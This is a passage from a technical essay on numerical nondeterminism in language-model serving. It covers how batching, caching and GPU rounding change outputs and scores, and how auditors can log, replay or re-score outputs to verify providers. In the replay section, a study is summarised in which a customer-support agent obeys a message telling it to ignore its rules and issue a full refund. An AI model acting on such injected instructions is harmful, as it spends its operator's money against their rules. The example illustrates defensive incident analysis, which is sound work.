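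Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found something similar when they ran one set-up eight times with the same starting programs and the same random seed for the search. Scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 puzzles. Part of the variation, with a standard deviation of 1.63 puzzles, was common to all the repeats within a run, so averaging those repeats could not remove it. The commercial model they called during the search had responded differently from run to run. Rounding is only one possible reason, and the experiment could not isolate it.

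Evaluators who use commercial services may not know whether their repeated runs are independent. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem in a single batch job, and they warn that caching or drift on the provider's side would violate their statistical assumptions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the score for one unchanged prompt on school maths problems ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% between runs under varying server load. That range could come from a shift that affected many answers together or from many answers changing independently.

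A shared state is more likely on a private server that always processes the test in batches of the same size than on a busy public server, where the batch keeps changing as each answer is generated and one run passes through many states. Evaluators can spread their repeats over different loads and times of day so that the shifts partly cancel. A deterministic mode would make the shift the same in every run but wouldn't make it zero, so the scores could all be wrong by the same amount.

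### Stochastic CHAOS and what it tests

Joshi and colleagues make a broader case against determinism, which they sum up as "deterministic inference kills". They argue that requiring one output per prompt hides a model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare harmful answers. They cite as a warning GLUE, a set of language tests published in 2018 that gave each model a single overall score. Models matched estimated human performance within about two years, but researchers later found that many relied on shortcuts, such as accidental patterns in how people had written the test items. Joshi and colleagues fear that developers who optimise for one fixed answer per prompt will repeat this mistake.

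One study tested 17 models on four GLUE tasks, using the original items and reworded versions that should have the same answers. Each model was scored both on a single greedy answer and on the most common of ten answers sampled at a temperature of about 0.7. The study divided each model's accuracy on the reworded items by its accuracy on the originals. For Anthropic's Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with voting, depending on the task. The ratio was also higher with voting for most of the other models.

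The comparison gives the stochastic condition an advantage, because voting can improve a model's answers. Wang describes a model that is right 60% of the time on every question. It scores about 60% on single samples, but its score approaches 100% with voting over enough of them. Some of the improvement Joshi and colleagues found may therefore come from voting rather than from abilities that greedy decoding had hidden.

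More importantly, the experiment doesn't test bitwise determinism. Joshi and colleagues equate their greedy condition with the deterministic inference that Thinking Machines advocates, but deterministic inference also allows seeded sampling, so an evaluator could take the same vote over ten repeatable answers. An evaluator could also use many seeds to look for the rare harmful answers they warn about. Their results are evidence against judging a model by one greedy answer, but they don't show that making many sampled answers repeatable does any harm.

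The p(1 − p) calculation supports Joshi and colleagues' narrower claim, that bitwise determinism should not be the default, better than their own experiments do. If an evaluator only needs an average, and success rates don't depend on the serving state, deterministic inference is slower and doesn't make the average more precise. Their worry about habits also has some merit. Engineers who always get the same answer to a prompt may forget to ask for others, especially with an engine like SGLang that uses the same seed by default.

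### The precedent in climate modelling

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Their simulations are chaotic, so a rounding difference in the last bit soon produces different weather. Developers of the Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate simulation, expect a repeat run to match bit for bit on the same machine with the same number of processors. A new machine or compiler usually makes this impossible. The developers used to check the change by simulating several hundred years, typically 400, and asking a senior climate scientist to judge whether the climate looked the same.

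*A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced that judgement with a statistical test. The researchers ran 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine, changing the starting temperatures by about one part in 10¹⁴ for each. The runs produced different weather but should have had the same statistical properties. For each run, they calculated global yearly averages of 120 quantities and combined them into uncorrelated components. Users then run three simulations on the new machine and compare 50 of these components with the original 151 runs. The new set-up fails if at least three components fall more than two standard deviations from the average in at least two of the three runs. The researchers chose these thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

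The test passed all five changes that should have affected only rounding, such as a different compiler. It also exposed a problem with one compiler version at an aggressive optimisation setting, where 38 components failed. The team expected all nine other machines to pass, but three failed narrowly, and repeated tests on two of those gave both passes and failures. Unlike an exact-match test, a statistical test of this kind can leave an evaluator unsure whether a small difference is a fault or normal variation.

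The method is now used routinely. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes its use in moving the model from the Yellowstone supercomputer to its successor, Cheyenne. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports a simpler version for another climate model, whose code an AI agent had translated into a different programming language.

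Averaging has not replaced exact matching in climate science. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that regression tests still often depend on identical bits, and that statistical tests are for cases where identical bits are unattainable but the scientific conclusions should not change. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes an ocean model whose developers use an automatic test that fails if a single bit differs on one device, but accept rounding differences when the model runs on several GPUs. An AI evaluator could likewise require exact replay on a fixed configuration and compare score distributions when the GPU or engine changes.

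Baker and colleagues also found a weakness in the test that matters for safety evaluation. They changed 11 settings that should have altered the simulated climate, and the test caught ten. The one it missed mainly affected extremes, such as heavy rainfall, and barely changed the yearly averages. An evaluator who compared only average refusal rates on two types of GPU could likewise miss a change that made a model comply with a few dangerous prompts.

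## The case for recording serving conditions and checking outputs afterwards

Supporters of the third position would keep standard serving at full speed and have operators record enough for someone to check any output later. The other two approaches help little with an output that a model has already produced on an ordinary server, because operators have to switch on a deterministic mode before the model runs, and averaging describes how a model behaves over many runs. How much to record depends on what the person checking wants to find out.

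### Reading, re-scoring and replaying

A stored transcript is often enough for an auditor, who only wants to read what the model did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators must read the logs of agents (models that act through tools such as a search engine or a file system) because agents solve tasks in ways nobody anticipated. It adds that reading a few logs closely can be more useful than extra runs. A useful log holds more than the final answer. For example, the testing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves the full text sent to the model before each call, every tool call and every change to a file. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, since a name may not always refer to the same model.

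A transcript doesn't prove which model wrote it. To check, an auditor can re-score the answer by feeding it back through the claimed model and computing the probability of each token. If the model assigns many of the tokens a probability near zero, something else probably wrote them. Re-scoring is faster than generating the answer again because the model processes the whole text at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of three to five times. The same pass recovers the model's intermediate results, apart from small rounding differences, so researchers can often study what happened inside the model without replaying the original generation.

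Replay is useful when an auditor wants to change something in a run and see what follows. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, chooses to comply, pays the money back and sends a reply. The harmful action is the payment, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. To find that step, Shah's software goes back to each step in the run, restores the agent's state from just before it, and has the model choose again and continue. It repeats this many times for each step, and it identifies the cause as the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome.

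This method needs a complete record of the agent's state, but not bit-identical outputs. Shah accepts that commercial services vary and reports how often a repeated call leads to the same action. Bit-exact replay has narrower uses, such as showing that a prompt edit rather than rounding changed a particular answer, or verifying exactly what a provider says it ran.

### What replaying an agent requires

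An agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. A search repeated in June may find pages that didn't exist in March, and the agent may then act differently even if the model's arithmetic is identical. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies stored results or a frozen copy of the environment.

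Stored results work only while the agent makes the same calls. If one changed token leads it to look up a different customer, the stored list contains no matching result, so the experimenter needs a rule for unmatched calls or a working copy of the database. If the agent can alter the database, the experimenter must also reset it before each attempt.

Khatchadourian recommends recording each tool's name, arguments, results and errors, and keeping retries separate from first attempts. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same faulty trade record three times. It decided to quarantine the record every time, but called the tool that alerts a human only in the first run. Across 50 cases of this type, all three decisions matched in 84%, but the sequence of tool calls matched in only 26%. The logs didn't reliably keep the arguments and results, so they couldn't show why the runs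 diverged.

### Identical bits from standard serving

Cankaya tested whether the model's own computation can repeat exactly without a deterministic mode. He ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another popular library for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs were bit-identical when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting each layer among GPUs stayed the same.

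A100 GPUs from two hosting companies gave identical results, and so did the H100 and H200, which share the same arithmetic circuits. The effects of software updates were less predictable. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed nothing on the A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed a Qwen model's intermediate results by 1–5%.

The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave identical results on every run with a kernel called Marlin. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on a kernel that uses atomic additions, and the results varied from run to run. Results from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also varied because of its integer format. Logging batch sizes can't fix this, so the operator would have to use a different kernel.

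For all other cases, Cankaya lists five things to record:

1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the server used
3. how the operator divided the model among GPUs, separately for reading prompts and generating answers
4. the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

The first four items belong to the serving configuration and rarely change. The fifth adds about 1,000 whole numbers for a 1,000-token answer. Since the wording of the other requests doesn't matter, an auditor could replace them with dummy requests.

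A real server may need a longer log. Cankaya notes that if the server reads new prompts and generates tokens in the same step, the operator must also record which requests were at which stage and how long each was. A server that reuses cached text would presumably have to log how much of each prompt came from the cache, since that also affects how an engine groups its sums. Replaying a sampled answer also requires the seed and sampling settings. Cankaya's repeatability tests held the batch size fixed, which is easier than replaying an answer from a busy server where requests join and leave all the time. A single missing entry in a busy server's log could make a replay fail even if the operator was honest.

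A reader raised a broader version of this worry in the comments on Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026). The reader argued that exact replay requires every library, compiler and custom kernel to behave as before, so any update can break it. Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are already the norm for inference. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step builds on the one before and auditors can't easily check a random sample.

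### Recomputing a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor

An auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the operator, and replaying on a different one can hide some changes in serving conditions. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, a change in the format of 4-bit weights produced a difference more than 20 times the normal one between the two GPUs. A change in batch size, or in how the operator had divided the model, was undetectable.

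Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that predicts a GPU's results using only an ordinary processor. It copies how the GPU's matrix circuits align, truncate and add numbers, and follows each kernel's order of addition. GPUs also use fast approximations for functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded the GPU's answer for every possible 32-bit input in a four-gigabyte table.

The emulator reproduced Qwen3-4B almost perfectly. In the attention part of one layer, all 71 million values matched for a 4,000-token text. A run through all 36 layers also matched an A100 exactly for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. The main failure was on the H100 with 100-token texts, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't cover. In one matrix multiplication, 37.9% of the values differed, typically by one or two of the smallest steps the format allows. The emulator also doesn't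 yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduced the matrix circuits of three NVIDIA designs on an ordinary processor and matched every value in multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. In one of their examples, the same sum of four products comes to 0 on one GPU and 0.0020 on another. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the matrix multiplication in NVIDIA's closed library. Their open version matches the original bit for bit on the H100 and two newer GPUs, except where a bug affects the original. Closed software is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to exact replay.

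Cankaya proposes that the operator store a hash of the last layer's result for the final token for an auditor to compare, instead of every intermediate value. That result depends on the whole computation before it, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the provider used the declared model and set-up.

Cankaya sees rounding as useful evidence because, under standard serving, the bits depend on the batch size, so evaluators can use them to detect a provider that ran more requests than it declared. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence. It is already incomplete, because some neighbouring batch sizes give identical bits, and for prompts above about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting the numerical results of processing the prompt.

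### How many outputs to check

An auditor of a large service can check only a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the records are false and the auditor checks k of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest record, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false and the auditor checks 3,200, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the same 3,200 checks work for a service with a million records or a billion. For records of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day would occupy about three server processors. Emulating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many.

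The formula applies only if each check has an independent chance of finding a fault. Cankaya's 3,200 records come from 50 batches of 64. If a misconfigured machine spoils whole batches, the auditor has only 50 independent chances, and P falls to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Drawing each record from a different batch avoids this.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it does so only with probability d, f × d replaces f. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches only 1% of the false answers. The product is again 0.1%, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection. A weak check can therefore work if cheating is common and honest answers never trigger it.

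Random sampling is unlikely to find a single false record. If one of a million records is false, checking 3,200 at random has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. This matters less for evaluations, because an auditor can recheck all 500 answers in a typical safety test, and someone investigating an incident already knows which output to check.

### Accepting small differences

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks outputs without requiring identical bits. It re-scores an answer using the same random seed as the provider, which leaves very few tokens the provider could honestly have chosen.

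In the recipe sentence, "eggs" and "butter" have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, so without the seed an auditor can't tell which word an honest provider would have returned. With the seed, the auditor can recompute the number that the engine added to each token's logit before picking the highest total. Suppose it added 0.7 for "eggs" and 0.2 for "butter". Because the logits are almost equal, "eggs" should have won by about 0.5. If the provider returned "butter", that token gets a score of 0.5, which is a large gap to attribute to rounding. A token that matches the one the auditor expected scores zero. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from honest runs.

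The team tested three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method could distinguish 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Even a misconfigured model often picks the expected token more than 95% of the time, so evidence accumulates slowly.

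Differences in hardware make small faults harder to detect. For one Qwen model, the average score was enough to reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the auditor and provider used the same set-up, but not when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. Running this model in Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM caused differences about as large as the 8-bit cache did. The team considered these differences too large to be harmless noise, so they left the Transformers runs out of their main honest baseline. They add that users must decide for themselves how much difference to accept.

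A second method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider save a compressed copy of the model's intermediate results. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens, and in the easiest cases needs less than one byte of storage per token. But it confirms only that the claimed model processed the text, and a provider could run the model on text from somewhere else. Token-DiFR also checks that the model chose the words, so the team recommends using both methods for critical applications.

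### Exact or tolerant checking

Checks that tolerate small numerical differences are enough to catch most mistakes and substitutions made to save money, which do occur. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English prompts got answers with Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of companies serving an open Kimi model, in which some companies matched the reference version's tool use only 61–72% of the time. Detecting either problem doesn't require bit-exact replay. A provider that saves money with a smaller model or coarser weights changes a large share of its outputs, so evidence of the switch accumulates quickly.

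Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, make the strongest case for tolerance. To let users check work done on any mixture of GPUs with ordinary kernels, they measure how much honest results vary for each operation in a model and accept anything within those limits. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation and check only that. In tests on four models, no honest result failed and no deliberately altered result passed. Looser limits, based on the worst rounding error mathematically possible, let through up to 2.4% of the altered results for a Qwen model. But the tests used FP32, and the lower-precision formats usually used for language models would need wider limits.

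Any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some room to make deliberate changes that look like rounding. Badash and colleagues object that limits based on typical errors come with no formal guarantee. This is a good reason for rival states to prefer exact replay when checking each other's compliance. Most evaluators face careless providers more often than hostile ones, so a check with a tolerance that works across GPUs is usually the better choice for them.

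The choice also depends on how much text there is to check. Token-DiFR can verify thousands of tokens together, but a 40-token refusal may contain no token that shows the provider used the wrong weights. An exact check of the intermediate results can verify a single short answer, because different weights almost always change the bits of those results even when the words are the same.

Cankaya's draft points out that when an exact check fails, the mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. An incomplete log would also produce a mismatch. If mismatches are frequent even when no one has cheated, auditors will learn to excuse them and could miss real cheating. Before relying on exact replay, the two sides need to test how often it fails when no one has cheated and agree on how to investigate a failure.

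### What providers may refuse to disclose

All these checks need information that only the provider has. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that re-running a computation requires the weights, the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and that customers of a closed model never have them. Providers guard their weights closely and may also object to sharing batch records, which could reveal how much traffic they handle, though a list of batch sizes contains no user text.

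Providers could commit to their records without publishing them. Under Cankaya's proposal, the operator gives the auditor a signed hash of each record when it is made and keeps the record itself. The auditor later picks a random subset, and the operator opens those records inside a secure environment that reports only whether they pass. If the operator had rewritten a record, its hash would no longer match.

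Cryptographic proofs could keep the weights hidden as well. In Guo and colleagues' system, auditors send requests that look like any other customer's, and the provider proves how far its logits were from those of a full-precision reference model. The prototype reduced throughput by about 1%. Song's proofs cover individual answers and also conceal the hidden instructions. Producing one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds on a GPU, but an ordinary processor can check a proof in about ten milliseconds. Both systems allow for rounding differences, so an outsider verifying a closed model will probably have to accept some numerical tolerance.

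All of this depends on the provider's cooperation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for commercial AI services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against a provider that customers could adopt on their own. Customers can check an open model by requesting greedy answers and re-scoring them on a trusted copy, as Karvonen and colleagues did with several companies serving a Llama model. This covers only greedy requests, so it provides little evidence about the sampled answers that most users receive. If the model is closed and the provider won't cooperate, an evaluator can keep transcripts and repeat the test but can't confirm which model produced the answers.

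## How large numeric noise is and whether it averages out

Averaging reduces numeric noise only if rounding spoils about as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. If rounding mostly changes answers in one direction, the score shifts, and more runs under the same conditions repeat the error. Most published measurements show a random spread rather than a lasting shift. The size of the spread depends mainly on how long the answers are and how many questions the test has.

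### How quickly texts diverge

Chu and colleagues measured how often batching changes a token. They ran five open models on two maths tests and a programming test, and compared each request's output in a larger batch with its output in a batch-invariant reference run. They counted only positions where the two outputs had matched so far, because the first difference could cause later ones. The token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of these positions. The rate was 0.3% to 0.6% for the two Llama models and 1.0% to 1.2% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

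If each token changes with probability q, independently of the others, the share of n-token outputs that stay identical is

(1 − q)^n

If each token has a 0.4% chance of differing, about 13% of 500-token outputs would stay identical (0.996^500), and half of all outputs would differ within about 170 tokens. At 1.1% per token, only about one in 250 outputs of 500 tokens would stay identical.

The tokens are not independent, because some prompts lead to more near-ties than others, so more outputs should stay unchanged than the average rate implies. Chu and colleagues also corrected each changed token and let the model continue. Answers needed an average of 0.9 to 2.4 corrections, depending on the model, to match the reference completely.

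Differences are more common when the hardware varies too. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on MATH500 in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in BF16, between 78% and 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the set-ups. For the DeepSeek model, the first difference came after 65 tokens on average. In FP16, a 16-bit format with steps eight times finer than BF16's, it came after 395 tokens. In FP32 it came after 1,826 tokens, and only 6% of the answers differed.

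### Short answers to many questions

Outputs with different text often give the same answer. This happened with two models that Xin and colleagues tested on GSM8K, a school maths test. The researchers used greedy decoding and sent the 1,319 problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
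| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Score, 8 at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Score, 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Score, all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |
| Score in deterministic mode | 93.63% | 94.69% |

For each model, the best and worst scores under standard serving are only four problems apart, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. If each of Qwen's 33 unstable answers were a coin toss between right and wrong, the number of right answers would have a standard deviation of √33/2, or about 2.9, which is about 0.2 percentage points of the score. The same calculation for Llama's 16 unstable answers gives 0.15 points. Each model's three measured scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. The scores also show no consistent trend with load, since Qwen's rose slightly while Llama's rose and then fell.

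Question noise, the error from testing on a limited sample of questions, is about three times larger than numeric noise of 0.2 points. For a score near 94% on 1,319 problems, the standard error from question noise is √(0.94 × 0.06/1,319), or about 0.65 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding the numeric noise raises the total only to about 0.7 points.

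In the deterministic mode, Qwen solved one to five fewer problems than under standard serving, and Llama's score exactly matched one of its three standard-serving scores. Xin and colleagues did not test these differences problem by problem, but each score has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points, so the results provide no evidence that the deterministic mode is better or worse.

*Dating the Model* found that changing the date in a model's hidden instructions, or rewording them, affected accuracy more than the rounding differences caused by changing the batch size, number format or type of GPU.

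*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Changing the number format or GPU barely affected average accuracy, but it changed the result on 0.5% to 2.5% of individual items in question-answering tests and 3% to 10% in coding tests.

### Long answers to few questions

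Yuan and colleagues report a much more alarming-looking result, their best known: the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, can vary by up to 9% under greedy decoding. This figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, as much as 44 of the school maths problems in Xin and colleagues' test.

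A standard deviation of 9.15 points is 2.7 problems, about what would result if the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 30. By the earlier estimate of sampling noise, a single run with random sampling should vary by about 6.4 points. With only twelve scores, the measured standard deviation is uncertain by about a fifth, so the two figures are not far apart. For this model, changing the hardware or batch size under greedy decoding has much the same effect as drawing a new random sample.

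Reasoning models are especially sensitive to numeric noise because they write thousands of tokens before answering. On AIME, the length of the DeepSeek model's answer to the same problem varied across set-ups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the figure was 211 tokens, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.71 points. An apparent reduction in a model's reasoning length could therefore be due to a change of GPU.

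More questions reduce the spread sharply. On MATH500, where each problem is worth 0.2 points, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. MATH500's problems are also easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test length. But the standard deviation was still only 1.19 points on a programming test that Yuan and colleagues class as hard.

The 12 set-ups differ in hardware as well as batch size, so the 9.15 figure doesn't measure how much scores would vary on a single server as its load changes. When only the batch size changed, the standard deviation on AIME was 3.3 points with two L40S GPUs and 13.5 with four. With A100 GPUs, it was 5.8 points with two and 5.1 with four. Each of these figures comes from just three scores, and Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern as to which changes made accuracy vary most. In the earlier comparison with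 fresh seeds, averaging 64 random samples per problem brought the spread on AIME below half a point.

### Agents at temperature zero

Agents have even more opportunities to diverge, because a changed token can lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the next prompt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the programs that give an agent its tools and instructions), at temperature zero and at its recommended temperature, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

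At temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and it was no smaller than at the recommended temperature in any of the six combinations. Greedy decoding only delayed the first difference. For a model called DeepSWE, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56.

In one task, the agent had to change how the Django web framework divides results into pages. Two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

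Factors other than numeric noise may also have contributed to this spread. Tools can return different results or take longer on some runs, and one of the models ran on its developer's commercial service, where the researchers couldn't control the server. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the effect of rounding in these tests.

If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a run's score can't exceed √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the average success rate. For the six combinations at temperature zero, this limit is between 1.7 and 2.1 points, and every measured standard deviation is below its own limit. Independent variation in each task is therefore enough to explain the spread, though a disturbance common to a whole run could also have contributed.

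*WatchPoint* (2026) reports similar instability in agents that build websites. Two sets of first attempts used the same model at temperature zero and should have matched, but their results differed on 113 of 980 tasks. A second model's results differed on 104 of 820 tasks. If each of the 113 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the two overall scores would typically differ by only about one point. But the tasks come from 50 projects, and in one project the pass rate fell from 30% to zero. Scores broken down by project or type of task will be much noisier than the total. *WatchPoint* did not isolate the cause, so these differences may not come from rounding alone.

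### What prefix caching changes

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) separated rounding from the other causes by studying prefix caching, in which a server reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so the server can reuse results for most of each prompt. Patodiya ran 80 tool-use tasks with greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so the batch never varied. With prefix caching off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and reported probabilities in all ten combinations of model, engine and weight format.

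Turning the cache on changed the agent's sequence of outputs in many tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on the open engine llama.cpp, the sequence differed from the uncached run in 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. Those figures come from one task order. Over ten random orders, with a second cache in the engine switched off, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%. Task order affected which tasks changed but had little effect on how many.

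Patodiya found that an increase in near-ties was only a minor reason for the extra sensitivity of models with compressed weights. From 16-bit to 3-bit weights, the share of near-ties rose only about 1.2-fold, while the change that caching made to the gap between the top two logits grew 4.9-fold. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them with the 16-bit kernels, the share of changed tasks fell from about 82% to 33%. The extra sensitivity therefore came mainly from how this engine computes with compressed weights.

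Small effects also accumulate over long tasks. On single maths questions with 16-bit weights, caching changed only 3.5% of the texts. An agent's task involved about ten requests. If each request had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of the tasks would change somewhere (1 − 0.965^10), which is not far from the 37.4% that Patodiya measured.

A rerun can differ even when the cache is on both times, since the first run leaves material in the cache for the next. In llama.cpp, most of this effect came from the second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default. With 4-bit weights, 31 of 80 tasks changed between two consecutive runs when this cache was on, and one changed when it was off. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each request, the outputs always repeated exactly. Evaluators who want independent runs should therefore restart the server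 or clear its caches between runs.

### Whether caching makes models better or worse

Patodiya found no clear change in average accuracy, but the agent tasks provide little evidence on this question. The models solved only 1% to 19% of them, so few results could change from right to wrong. The school maths problems are better evidence because the models solved them about 90% of the time. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) made a similar comparison on 200 reasoning problems, between a cache built while the model was writing and one recomputed from the same text. In BF16, 166 continuations and 49 final answers differed, while in FP32 none of the text differed.

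The table counts the flips in each direction.

| Test | Answers compared | Right only with the reused cache | Right only with fresh computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patodiya, agent tasks | 800 | 12 | 7 |
| Patodiya, school maths | 1,300 | 13 | 7 |
| *Stage-Replay Divergence*, reasoning | 200 | 9 | 11 |

If n flips are equally likely to go either way, the difference between the number in each direction has a standard deviation of √n. For 20 flips this is about 4.5, so gaps of six and two are consistent with chance. But these tests can't rule out a small shift. Patodiya's 95% interval for the effect of caching on the maths score runs from −0.15 to +1.15 points. At the same rate of flips, an evaluator would need about 2,500 answers to detect a half-point shift at two standard errors.

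Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that rounding pushes results in a consistent direction rather than averaging out. They ran three models on GSM8K in FP16, each with greedy decoding and two kinds of random sampling. Accuracy was higher with the KV cache than without it in eight of the nine combinations.

This result may not apply to ordinary evaluations, for several reasons. Chodavarapu and Xu compared normal generation with a version that recomputes the entire text for every new token, whereas the other two studies compared ways of processing text that a server might use. They also stopped every answer after 128 tokens. Many worked solutions are longer than that, so a small change in wording could decide whether the model reached its final number before the limit. All of their outputs changed, compared with 3.5% in Patodiya's 16-bit test, which suggests that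 the two experiments measured different things. The nine combinations also involve only three models, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

Grading can also cause flips unrelated to whether an answer is right. Patodiya's first grading program accepted answers only in the format the prompt requested, and it wrongly failed between 13% and 37% of the uncached answers. A change in wording could then turn a pass into a fail even when the numerical answer was the same. Correcting the program cut the number of flips to about a quarter of what it had been.

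### When to ignore, average or investigate

Evaluators can usually ignore numeric noise when a test has many short-answer questions and the score gap is several points. The noise matters more in a close comparison of two models on the same questions, because much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out but the numeric noise does not. With the 0.2-point spread from Xin and colleagues' test, the difference between two single greedy runs would have a numeric error of about 0.3 points, so a half-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better. Ignoring numeric noise is also unsafe when the claim is about individual prompts, such as whether a model ever complies with a dangerous request.

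Averaging is the better choice for reasoning models on small tests, and for agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. The formula leaves out question noise, so the result applies only to these 500 tasks.

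Averaging more runs does not remove a real shift in scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found such a shift when they changed the temperature. In one scaffold, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Each figure averages ten runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, and the 11-point gap is far too large to be chance. A developer who switched to greedy decoding (temperature zero) to reduce noise would have lost about a third of this agent's successes without making its scores steadier.

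The same approach can test a change in serving conditions. The evaluator runs the same questions several times under each condition, in varying order and with the caches cleared, and counts the flips in each direction. If one direction leads by more than about twice √n, and the lead survives a second set of runs, it is unlikely to come from rounding that resolves near-ties at random. The next step is to look for a fault or a changed setting. Patodiya cites a vLLM bug report in which accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when prefix caching interacted with the engine's recomputation of earlier text. Averaging more runs on that server would not have removed the error.

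## Whether a deterministic mode still measures the model people use

The main objection to requiring bitwise determinism is that the public uses standard serving, so a score from a deterministic mode measures a different system. The objection would hold if the deterministic mode changed the model's average behavior, or if standard serving had faults that the deterministic mode lacks, because tests in that mode would miss them.

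### Average behaviour

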